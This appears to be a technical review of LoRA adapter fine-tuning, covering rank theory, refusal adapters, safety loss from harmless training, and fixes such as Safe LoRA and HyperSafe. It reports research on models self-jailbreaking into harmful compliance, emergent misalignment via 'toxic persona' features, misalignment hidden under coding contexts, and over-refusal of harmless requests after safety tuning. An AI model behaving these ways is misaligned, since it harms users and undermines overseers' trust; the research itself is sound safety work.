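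- The useful directions of the two tasks are orthogonal, meaning at right angles.
- The noise is weak.
- Learning even the weakest part of the new task reduces the error more than removing the noise that comes through the strongest part of the base weights.

The tasks are scaled so that a matrix of zeros has the same loss, C, on both. A task's intrinsic dimension, d, is the stable rank of its Θ.

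The first theorem covers full fine-tuning, which learns the new task perfectly but has a loss of at least C on the base task, as bad as having no weights. This happens because the base weights use directions that contain only noise in the new task, so training reduces those weights to zero.

According to the second theorem, an adapter of rank r cannot learn a new task that has too many dimensions:

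L(new) ≥ C(1 − r/d(new))

For a new task of dimension 10, a rank-1 adapter leaves at least 90% of C. If the adapter's rank r is larger than the new task's dimension d(new), this lower bound is zero.

The third theorem covers an adapter with enough rank. If the matrix for the new task has rank k and r is at least k, the adapter learns the new task almost perfectly, and

L(base) ≤ C(r − k)/d(base) + a small term from the noise

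The adapter uses k of its r directions for the new task. Training can still lower the loss by using the other r − k to erase base weights that respond to noise, starting with the strongest components. By the definition of stable rank, the strongest component holds 1/d(base) of the total squared size, and no other component holds more. Erasing r − k components therefore removes at most a fraction (r − k)/d(base) of C.

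Suppose refusal needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 4, an excess of 3. The table shows the bound for three dimensions that Xue and Mirzasoleiman use.

| Intrinsic dimension of the base task | Calculation | Largest loss on the base task |
|---|---|---|
| 118.5 | 3/118.5 | 2.5% of C |
| 15.5 | 3/15.5 | 19% of C |
| 1.2 | 3/1.2 | No useful limit, since the result is 250% of C |

The same amount of excess rank, beyond what the new task needs, therefore does much less harm when the base ability is spread over many directions. If there is no excess, the base task loses almost nothing, however many directions it uses.

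### Where the assumptions may fail

Orthogonality is the least realistic assumption. A question about making a toxic gas and a GPQA question about the same reaction share words, facts and probably many activation directions. An update that acts on the shared directions will affect the answers to both. Over-refusal is a sign of this overlap, because it means the update also affects responses to harmless requests.

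Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured how far real updates overlap with the original weights. On the 14B model, rank-4 adapters overlapped less than full fine-tuning in most modules, but sometimes only slightly. They then tried to reduce the overlap further with a penalty during training, which brought no consistent improvement. Removing the parts of a finished update along the 64 main directions of the original weights made the model less safe, so they enlarged what remained by up to 25%. The best versions gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning on AIME and GPQA and a slightly better one on MBPP+, but a slightly worse one on HumanEval+. If overlap with the main directions caused most of the lost reasoning, removing it should have helped more clearly.

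The theorem on full fine-tuning also describes training that runs until the weights stop changing. In the linear model, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in the refusal weights by 1 − 2ηs² and the base weights by 1 − 2ησ², where η is the learning rate. With s = 1, σ = 0.1 and η = 0.25, these factors are 0.5 and 0.995. After ten steps, the model has learned 99.9% of the refusal weights and still has 95% of its base weights. Stopping there would preserve the base task without limiting the rank.

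Forgetting is slow in this example because the noise is weak, as the theorems assume. Adam enlarges small gradients, so forgetting could be faster in a real model. Even so, the large losses after five passes over DirectRefusal may have a more direct cause, such as the model learning to skip its chain of thought.

It is also unclear whether reasoning has a high intrinsic dimension. Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapter gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct most of the reasoning gain of full fine-tuning, so the change that adds reasoning can have a very low rank. The finished ability could still depend on many directions, because the adapter builds on what the chat model could already do. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses LoRA to measure the intrinsic dimension of reasoning tasks, defined as the fewest trainable dimensions that reach a target score. This measures the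 size of the change needed to learn a task, whereas the theorems depend on the number of directions that the learned ability uses.

### Conflicting results from chat models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also trained refusal adapters on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and did not find a good trade-off between safety and instruction following. They argue that this supports their theory because instruction following has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning and so tolerates less excess rank.

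However, the bound can't explain much damage from a rank-1 adapter, because rank 1 exceeds what refusal needs only in matrices where refusal needs no change.

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that refusal adapters work well on larger chat models. They trained on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses, and no harmless examples. The table compares adapters with full fine-tuning on the same data. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the other columns are percentages.

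| Model and training | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| With full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| With adapter | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| With full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| With adapter | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.5 | 45.6 |

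The adapters removed most unsafe answers and lowered MMLU and MATH-500 scores by at most one point. Two other models lost more, with Mistral-7B-Instruct dropping 3.5 points on MMLU and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct dropping 3.8 on MATH-500.

After full fine-tuning, Llama scored well below 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. Mou and colleagues read the fully tuned models' answers and found frequent refusals of harmless requests. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge was therefore probably over-refusal, whereas under the linear model the loss would come from erased weights.

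The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results on chat models:

| | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Mou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of chat models | 1.5B | 7B to 14B |
| Learning rate for adapters | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Learning rate for full fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 0.000001 |
| Safety tests | Plain harmful requests | Mainly jailbreaks |
| Abilities to preserve | Instruction following | Conversation, knowledge, mathematics and code |

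Model size is a plausible explanation. Lee and colleagues' smaller models over-refused more after DirectRefusal training, and a model that refuses harmless instructions will also score poorly on following them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate five times as high for adapters, which may also matter. The safety test could matter too, since a chat model that already refuses many plain requests has less room to improve on them than on jailbreaks, which could make adapters look less useful.

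The studies also tried to preserve different abilities, but that is a weaker explanation. The Qwen2.5-7B and Llama adapters lowered scores on MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows instructions in conversation, by no more than 0.12 points. If excess rank easily harmed instruction following, adapters at Mou and colleagues' usual rank of 8 should have lowered the scores more.

Mou and colleagues also found that very high ranks weakened the safety gain and very low ranks caused a larger loss of general ability, which is the opposite of what the theorems predict. They kept α at 16, so higher ranks also had smaller scaling factors, which could account for both effects. Their best rank for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was 16, although rank 1 was enough for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The training data may explain this difference, because more varied data may need more directions. Their dataset covers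 nine kinds of harm and 15 kinds of jailbreak, with responses by GPT-4, while every DirectRefusal example has the same one-sentence chain of thought.

Mou and colleagues also explain their results by orthogonality. They compared the eight main input directions of each update with the eight main directions of the original matrix. The largest cosine (0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical ones) was usually below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations would also usually have a cosine below 0.1. The comparison covers only eight of the original matrix's directions, so it can't show that an adapter avoids the ones used for reasoning.

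The measurements of activations are more convincing. Adapters moved the activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though they changed the weights more in most layers. A selective update should have this effect because Ax is small for harmless inputs and large for harmful ones, so even a large update can leave harmless answers almost unchanged.

Mou and colleagues did not test reasoning models, so the two studies have no model in common. A clearer comparison would be to train the same adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with a separately chosen learning rate for each, and test both on instruction following and mathematics. If intrinsic dimension is the cause, instruction following should fall more than mathematics within the same model. Repeating the experiment with the 1.5B versions would show how much the result depends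 on model size.

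## Loss of safety after adapter training

An adapter trained only on harmless data can make a model answer harmful requests that it previously refused. Most of the evidence comes from chat models, whose developers trained them to refuse such requests. R1-Distill models refuse much less even before adapter training, so the training can't reduce their refusals as much.

The adapter's update, s(Ax)B, shows how training on harmless data can make a model less safe. Suppose a simplified input x has two numbers, the first high for any question and the second high only for a harmful one. A mathematics question gives x = (2, 0), and a harmful question gives x = (2, 3). Training on mathematics could produce A = (1, 0), with B pointing towards a direct answer. Ax is 2 for both questions, so the adapter pushes the model equally hard towards answering each. The training data contains no harmful requests,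 so the loss doesn't penalise this.

### Harmful answers from chat models

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 22 harmless datasets, with one adapter per dataset. The tasks included question answering, mathematics, code, classification and following general instructions. The table gives the average percentage of harmful responses before and after training for 12 of these tasks. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories.

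| Test set | Llama: before | Llama: after | Qwen: before | Qwen: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 4.0 | 22.4 | 3.6 | 19.2 |
| AdvBench | 0.2 | 23.3 | 0.6 | 18.6 |
| HEx-PHI | 4.0 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 30.8 |

Aliev and colleagues summarise the Llama and Qwen results as a rise from 1–5% to 19–31%, although both models started below 1% on AdvBench. These figures are averages, and the AdvBench results show that the rates vary widely between tasks.

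| Training task | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| News classification (AG News) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| School science, multiple choice (ARC) | 33.8 | 0.2 |
| Everyday physical reasoning, multiple choice (PIQA) | 40.4 | 67.7 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 64.0 | 24.0 |
| General instructions (OpenHermes) | 85.6 | 70.2 |

Training on mathematics, the usual subject for reasoning adapters, reduced safety only slightly. Training on general instructions reduced it the most, perhaps because it teaches the model to answer all kinds of requests.

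Llama's harmful rate on BeaverTails after training on ARC is reported inconsistently, as 41.7% in the main results and 8.6% in a later comparison with full fine-tuning. Using the lower figure would reduce the BeaverTails average from 22.4% to 19.7%, which would not change the overall finding. Across the four tasks in the later comparison, the adapters averaged 21.8% harmful responses and full fine-tuning averaged 14.6%, so the small size of a low-rank update is not enough to keep a model refusing harmful requests.

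Adapters for medical questions and for another general instruction set, OpenOrca, also substantially weakened refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to *RefusalGuard* (2026).

### How models, data and judges change the result

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found a less consistent effect. They trained adapters for four chat models on five harmless datasets, at ranks 16 and 64, for up to five passes over the data. They asked each model 1,840 harmful questions and used Llama-Guard-3-8B to label the responses. Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check. For each of these, the table gives the percentage of harmful responses from the most accurate checkpoint, which a developer would probably use.

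| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Qwen3-4B started with the highest harmful rate and became much safer on three of the four datasets. The two 8B models changed little, apart from Qwen3-8B on ARC.

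The high ARC figures for the Qwen models are misleading. Training on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and the Qwen3-4B checkpoint that Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined often did the same when asked a harmful question. Llama-Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe, although they contain no harmful information, so the model's lost ability to answer open questions was counted as a loss of safety.

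The same error could affect *HyperSafe*, which also includes tasks with very short answers and does not report whether the models' responses to harmful requests made sense. *HyperSafe* used a different judge, so the size of any error is unknown. But Llama's two highest rates on AdvBench followed training on Dolly and OpenHermes, which train models to write full answers, so one-letter responses are unlikely to explain those rates.

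Training length may also help explain why the two studies differ. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful responses generally increased during the first two passes and then decreased, while task accuracy usually kept improving. *HyperSafe* trained for three passes, so its adapters may not have trained long enough to become safer.

The same model can appear safer or less safe after training, depending on the test and the judge. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, but less safe on a selection of clearly harmful BeaverTails prompts. As Llama-3.2-1B trained on the general instruction set Alpaca, Llama-Guard classified fewer of its responses as harmful, while a second judge classified more of them as compliant. Both results can be correct, because a response can address a harmful request without containing anything dangerous.

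Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity as well as safety. A text's perplexity is higher when a language model assigns it a lower probability. Very high perplexity can mean that the responses are incoherent and the judge's labels are unreliable.

### Training on a teacher's safe answers

Even an adapter meant to improve safety can weaken it. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to teach three models to resist jailbreaks in several languages. They collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, without chains of thought, to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained rank-16 adapters to reproduce those answers. They then tested the models on MultiJail, which has 3,150 prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge.

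The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced an unsafe response. The last column comes from a second experiment that used only o1-mini's simple refusals.

| Model | Before | All teacher answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Llama's increase with all the teacher's answers was not statistically significant. The increases for Gemma and Qwen were significant, with averages of 19.7% and 8.6% over several random seeds. Full fine-tuning also raised Gemma's rate, to 19.8%, so LoRA was not the cause.

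Zhang and colleagues give three explanations, which they think compound one another:

- **Boundary answers.** About a third of o1-mini's answers were neither plain refusals nor harmful. They discussed sensitive history, for example, or steered a risky role-play towards something safe. A student may learn to engage with harmful requests without learning where the teacher stops.
- **Amplified flaws.** The teacher itself gave unsafe responses to 3.1% of the test prompts, and a student may copy and enlarge its weaknesses.
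- **Forgetting.** Training on a narrow task may erase some of the safety training that the student already had. Zhang and colleagues consider this the most important cause.

The experiment with simple refusals supports the first explanation. Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, and Gemma's increase was less than half as large. However, simple refusals made up 57% of the answers, so these models also trained on less data. Training on a random sample of the same size would show how much the smaller dataset contributed.

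The evidence for forgetting is weaker. All three models lost between 4 and 8 points on GSM8K, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of forgetting. But Llama and Qwen lost about as much after training on simple refusals, even though their safety improved, so whatever lowered their mathematics scores did not necessarily weaken their refusals.

Better language skills may explain part of Qwen's increase in unsafe responses. In Swahili and Javanese, which were missing from the training data, the adapter reduced the share of invalid responses by about 10%, and unsafe responses rose by a similar amount. Qwen's original score made it look safer than it was, because a model can't give a harmful answer if it can't form a sensible one.

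### Distilled reasoning models

No one seems to have published a measurement of refusal before and after training a harmless task adapter on an R1-Distill model. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It tested reasoning models, including R1-Distill and s1.1, that other developers had already trained on mathematics, science or code.

The reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with less than 5% for the models that Yong and Bach used as their starting points. This comparison fairly measures lost safety for s1.1-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples. It is less informative for most R1-Distill models because they started from models without refusal training.

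Some of the models argued themselves out of refusing in their chains of thought, without any trick from the user. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. One model, asked how to steal customers' card details, supposed that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. Others decided that a request was hypothetical, educational or for a story. Self-jailbreaking occurred in 20% to 60% of the harmful requests that the models complied with, depending on the model.

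In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought identified the request as harmful. When asked directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. Yong and Bach also searched s1.1's training data for common excuses such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" and found none, so the model had not copied them from its examples.

Yong and Bach measured s1.1-7B's activations and found signs that reasoning training made the model lean towards compliance even before it wrote anything. They also followed one chain of thought sentence by sentence and found signs that each excuse in it tended to lower the perceived harm of the request. When they steered the activations back towards perceived harm, the model began to refuse again.

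Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data produced a version of s1.1-7B that refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning performance. Including similar examples in a task adapter's training data would be an easy precaution.

### Why harmless training weakens refusal

One explanation is that refusal depends too heavily on the first few tokens of a response. A task adapter changes how answers begin, so it can disrupt refusal without affecting the model's knowledge of what is harmful. Aliev and colleagues adopt this explanation from earlier work on chat models.

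R1-Distill models may be especially vulnerable to this loss of safety. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some prompts, whether R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused depended on the first sentence of its chain of thought. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B showed the same pattern, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B decided more gradually. An adapter that changes only the opening sentence of an R1-Distill model's reasoning could therefore change whether it refuses, but nobody appears to have tested this with a task adapter.

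*RefusalGuard* offers another explanation, that the task update interferes with the activations the model uses to refuse. If so, removing the interfering part of the update should restore refusal and leave the task skill intact. However, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety often recovered with more training. This complicates the explanation, because safety should have kept falling if interference simply accumulated.

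Yong and Bach propose that training makes the model more willing to comply, even though it still recognises harm. Their classification results are strong evidence that reasoning models don't simply forget what is harmful. The results don't rule out the other two explanations, because a change in the opening tokens or in a refusal direction could be making the model more compliant.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

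Some adapters cause a different problem, called emergent misalignment. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or poor financial advice, makes the model give malicious or unethical answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, in a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code.

A very small update can make a model misaligned. Turner and colleagues (2025) did this with a single rank-1 adapter and reported a sudden change in the adapter's direction during training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, using adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. Both adapters made the model misaligned, but sudden changes in direction did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

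Rao and colleagues also tested the models on StrongREJECT and saw no strong effect. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from a loss of refusal, so testing for only one could miss the other.

A higher rank does not necessarily make the loss of safety worse. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), adapters trained on insecure code caused broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B most often at rank 1 and almost never at rank 64. The paper suggests that a larger adapter can learn the narrow task more precisely. In the 7B and 14B models, the misalignment rate was about 2% or less at every rank.

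The effect also occurs in reasoning models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's o3-mini by RL with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers about code, health, law or car maintenance. The model became misaligned on other topics too. Its chain of thought had often mentioned its role as ChatGPT, but after this training it sometimes described a different character, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Models rewarded for incorrect advice mentioned such characters on far more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice. The misaligned models did not always mention them, so a normal-looking chain of thought does not show that a model is safe.

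Wang and colleagues propose that the model already learned representations of such characters in its original training, and that bad examples strengthen them. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad examples, and found a feature for a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the models trained on bad examples. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination.

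This would explain why a rank-1 adapter is enough, since it only has to strengthen something the model already represents. It would also explain why RL can cause the effect even though each reward carries little information.

The evidence on reversing emergent misalignment is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw a similarly fast recovery, but their good financial advice was much longer than the bad advice. When they matched the lengths, most of the fast recovery disappeared.

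Standard tests can also miss an incomplete recovery. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an adapter for DeepSeek-V3.1 that was trained on insecure code. Later training on up to about 43,000 helpful and harmless examples reduced misalignment on the usual questions, but misalignment persisted when the system prompt (the instructions placed before the user's message) set up a coding context. An adapter's safety tests should therefore include prompts that resemble its training data.

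Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open-weight models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. They also warn that the usual tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues found for refusal. None of the emergent misalignment results described here comes from an R1-Distill model.

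### Safe LoRA: changing the update after training

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, introduced a repair that needs no data or further training. It uses two versions of the starting model, one with safety training and one without, such as Llama's chat and base models. For each adapted matrix, it has five steps:

1. Subtract the weights without safety training from those with it. The result, V, is called the alignment matrix.
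2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. Multiply the adapter's update, ΔW, by C.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW.
5. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, keep ΔW.

The threshold limits the damage to task performance because most layers keep their original update. Hsu and colleagues found that a good balance between safety and task performance required changing about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

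The formula in step 2 is a faster substitute for the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. If V is square and invertible, the exact projection is the identity matrix, so it leaves the update unchanged. The substitute rescales the update, multiplying its component along each singular direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the singular value for that direction. For example, if V has singular values 0.4 and 0.3, ‖V‖ is 0.5, and the two components shrink to 32% and 18% of their original size.

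Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by weakening the adapter in the selected layers, as well as by turning it towards safer directions. Shrinking the same updates by as much as Safe LoRA does, without changing their direction, would test this.

In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, Safe LoRA usually reduced harmful responses, but sometimes with a large downside. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For Safe LoRA, the researchers chose one checkpoint for safety and another for accuracy.

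| Model and task | Measure (%) | Ordinary adapter | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Accuracy | 68.5 | 49.7 | 67.8 |
| | Harmful | 6.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Accuracy | 76.8 | 71.0 | 81.6 |
| | Harmful | 7.0 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen, Science10k | Accuracy | 77.7 | 67.8 | 75.9 |
| | Harmful | 5.7 | 6.6 | 9.7 |

On GSM8K, choosing the most accurate version reduced safety only slightly. On Science10k, both versions of Qwen were less accurate and more harmful than Qwen with the ordinary adapter.

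Later variants change how the repair treats unsafe parts of the update. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges selected layers with those of a safety-tuned model instead of projecting them. *CSULoRA* (2026) uses only the main directions of V and splits the update into four parts, according to whether its input and output directions lie within those main directions. It keeps the part where both do and shrinks the other three instead of discarding them.

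Safe LoRA is difficult to apply to R1-Distill because it needs the weight difference between a model and a safer version of it, and these models have no official safer version. The difference between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B is available, but it reflects safety training on a different model. One could instead use the difference between R1-Distill with and without a refusal adapter, but that difference would have a very low rank, and an update projected onto so few directions could lose almost all of its task skill.

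### HyperSafe: a second network at run time

Aliev and colleagues' repair adds a small side network that uses the model's activations to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the side network's weights, so each newly adapted model gets its own version without further training.

The preparation has three steps, which developers carry out once for each starting model:

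1. Train adapters on 18 harmless tasks and merge each one into a copy of the starting model.
2. Train a side network for each copy, using harmful requests from BeaverTails and harmless prompts from the task.
3. Train the hypernetwork to produce each side network's weights from the activations of the corresponding model.

Repairing a new adapted model then takes four steps:

1. Run 50 prompts from its task through the model and average the activations at each layer.
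2. Give these averages to the hypernetwork, which produces a side network with 3% to 4% as many parameters as the model.
3. For each user prompt, let the side network compute a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful).
4. If the score is above 0.5, return a refusal. Otherwise, let the adapted model answer as usual.

The repair reduced harmful responses to below 1% for all 12 tasks on both chat models. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% on Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% on Qwen. The largest losses were on Llama, at 3.5 points for news classification and 3.4 for Dolly, probably because the side network blocked some harmless prompts.

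Blocking safe prompts is the main risk. When Aliev and colleagues removed the part of the hypernetwork's training that used safe test prompts, average accuracy on four tasks fell from 61.6% to 48.9%. The paper does not test jailbreaks or measure over-refusal on a set such as XSTest.

The repair also depends on the choice of preparation tasks. Without any instruction-following tasks, the harmful rate after repair rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. Those tasks had caused some of the largest safety losses, so the hypernetwork probably needs examples of severe damage.

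Using HyperSafe on R1-Distill would require repeating the whole preparation for that model. The approach could suit it, because Yong and Bach found that reasoning models still recognise harmful requests even when they answer them. The side network decides from the prompt, before the model generates reasoning that could lead it to comply.

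## Effects on specialist skills, general knowledge and the chain of thought

An adapter for medicine or finance can weaken a distilled reasoning model's other abilities, which researchers call forgetting. The model may lose general knowledge, follow instructions less reliably, or answer without reasoning first. Each of these needs its own test, because a model that no longer reasons can still do well on its specialist task.

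### A medical adapter on R1-Distill

In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MedReason, a set of about 32,700 medical questions with step-by-step reasoning. They used DeepSeek's own format for the reasoning. The table gives scores as percentages, and the medicine score is the average of three tests.

| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Medicine | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
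|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.6 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 47.0 | 34.2 | 82.0 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 44.9 | 32.5 | 82.6 | 45.0 | 43.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.8 | 81.8 | 47.1 | 43.4 |
| Full fine-tuning with context-free text | 52.5 | 51.7 | 84.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 |

The rank-256 adapter gained 5.4 points in medicine but lost 10.8 on AIME, 5.8 on LiveCodeBench and 9.6 on GPQA. The AIME scores come from four answers per question and the GPQA scores from one, so each loss is uncertain on its own, but three losses of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

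Training also shortened the model's reasoning. On the medical questions, the average response length fell from 6,737 to 5,301 with the rank-256 adapter and to 3,934 with full fine-tuning. These lengths are probably in characters, because the medical tests cut responses off at 2,048 tokens. The word "Wait", which often marks a self-correction, appeared 4.9 times per response before training, 3.1 times with the adapter and 2.4 times after full fine-tuning. Bansal and Sanghavi argue that medical questions need self-correction too, so a model that loses this behavior can't fully use its new knowledge.

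The cut-off may have inflated the medical gains. At about four characters per token, 6,737 characters is roughly 1,700 tokens, so the original model probably reached the cut-off on many questions before it finished answering. A model that reasons more briefly would finish more answers and score higher even if it had learned no medicine. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show how much of the gain remains.

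The last row of the table shows Bansal and Sanghavi's remedy. They gave the original model only the token that marks the start of a text, let it write whatever came next, and added these texts to the medical data. The training loss becomes

−log p(medical answer | question) − λ log p(context-free text)

The second term estimates, up to a constant, the KL divergence between the original model and the new one, so training penalises changes to the kind of text the original would write. The model kept its mathematics and programming scores and did better in medicine than with ordinary training. The method may work less well with adapters. When Bansal and Sanghavi combined it with a rank-256 adapter on OLMo-1B, a small base model, forgetting decreased slightly, but the GSM8K score fell from 20.2 to 11.8.

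*Gazal-R1* (2025) also used MedReason to train a medical adapter, again at rank 256, with DoRA and the √r scaling rule.

Adapters may also weaken the skill they are meant to teach. In *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026) trained adapters for three R1-Distill models on 1,000 GSM8K problems, with reasoning rewritten by GPT-4.1. The table shows the adapted models' scores on 300 MATH-500 problems after training without added opening phrases, beside DeepSeek's scores for the original models.

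| R1-Distill model | With adapter | Original, reported by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 48.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| Llama-8B | 70.7 | 89.1 |

The mathematics results don't include an unadapted model tested under the same conditions, so the adapters may not have caused the whole gap. Another possible cause is that Tomar and colleagues always chose the most probable next token, which DeepSeek had avoided doing.

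### Labels or reasoning traces: a financial classifier

Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, compared training on bare answers with training on reasoning traces. Their task was to sort financial headlines into 35 types of event. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, supplied a label and a reasoning trace for each of 200,000 headlines, and the researchers trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-8B on them in four ways:

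1. **Label only.** The adapter learns to give the label straight after the headline.
2. **Trace and label, one adapter.** The loss is λ times the average loss on the label plus 1 − λ times the average loss on the trace. Averaging each part separately stops a long trace from outweighing a short label.
3. **Trace and label, two adapters.** The two adapters share the total rank of 32. One learns from both losses and the other only from the label loss. Both are active on every token, and they merge into a single update after training.
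4. **Summarised traces.** Qwen3-32B shortens the traces before training.

Several measures use the probabilities that the model assigns to the 35 labels. Ranking accuracy is how often the correct label has the highest probability. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score penalise low probabilities for the correct label, so lower scores are better. Macro-F1 measures classification quality with equal weight for every class, however rare. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

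The table shows one group of runs with the same optimiser settings. Where traces were used, λ was 0.7.

| Measure | Before training | Label only | Trace and label | Two adapters, rank 16 each | Shortest summaries, one adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers (%) | 77.3 | 80.6 | 80.1 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Macro-F1 (%) | 64.5 | 69.8 | 67.6 | 65.6 | 68.1 |
| Ranking accuracy (%) | 52.6 | 83.3 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 76.9 |
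| NLL | 5.70 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| Brier score | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| MMLU-Pro (%) | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 63.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 52.7 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 48.8 | 55.4 |
| IFEval (%) | 84.3 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 83.9 | 82.9 |

Label-only training raised the probability of the correct label most. An NLL of 5.70 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.3%, and an NLL of 0.55 to about 58%. The accuracy of written answers rose by only 3.3 points. Ashkboos and colleagues conclude that label-only training works best and that traces add little beyond a possible small gain on MMLU-Pro.

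The probability measures favour label-only training, however, because they score each label directly after the headline, without a trace, whereas an adapter trained on traces has learned to give the label after one. The effect was large in the runs with λ = 1, where ranking accuracy reached just 56.7%. The training text in those runs still included the traces, but only the label counted towards the loss, so the adapter had probably learned to read the label off the trace instead of classifying the headline.

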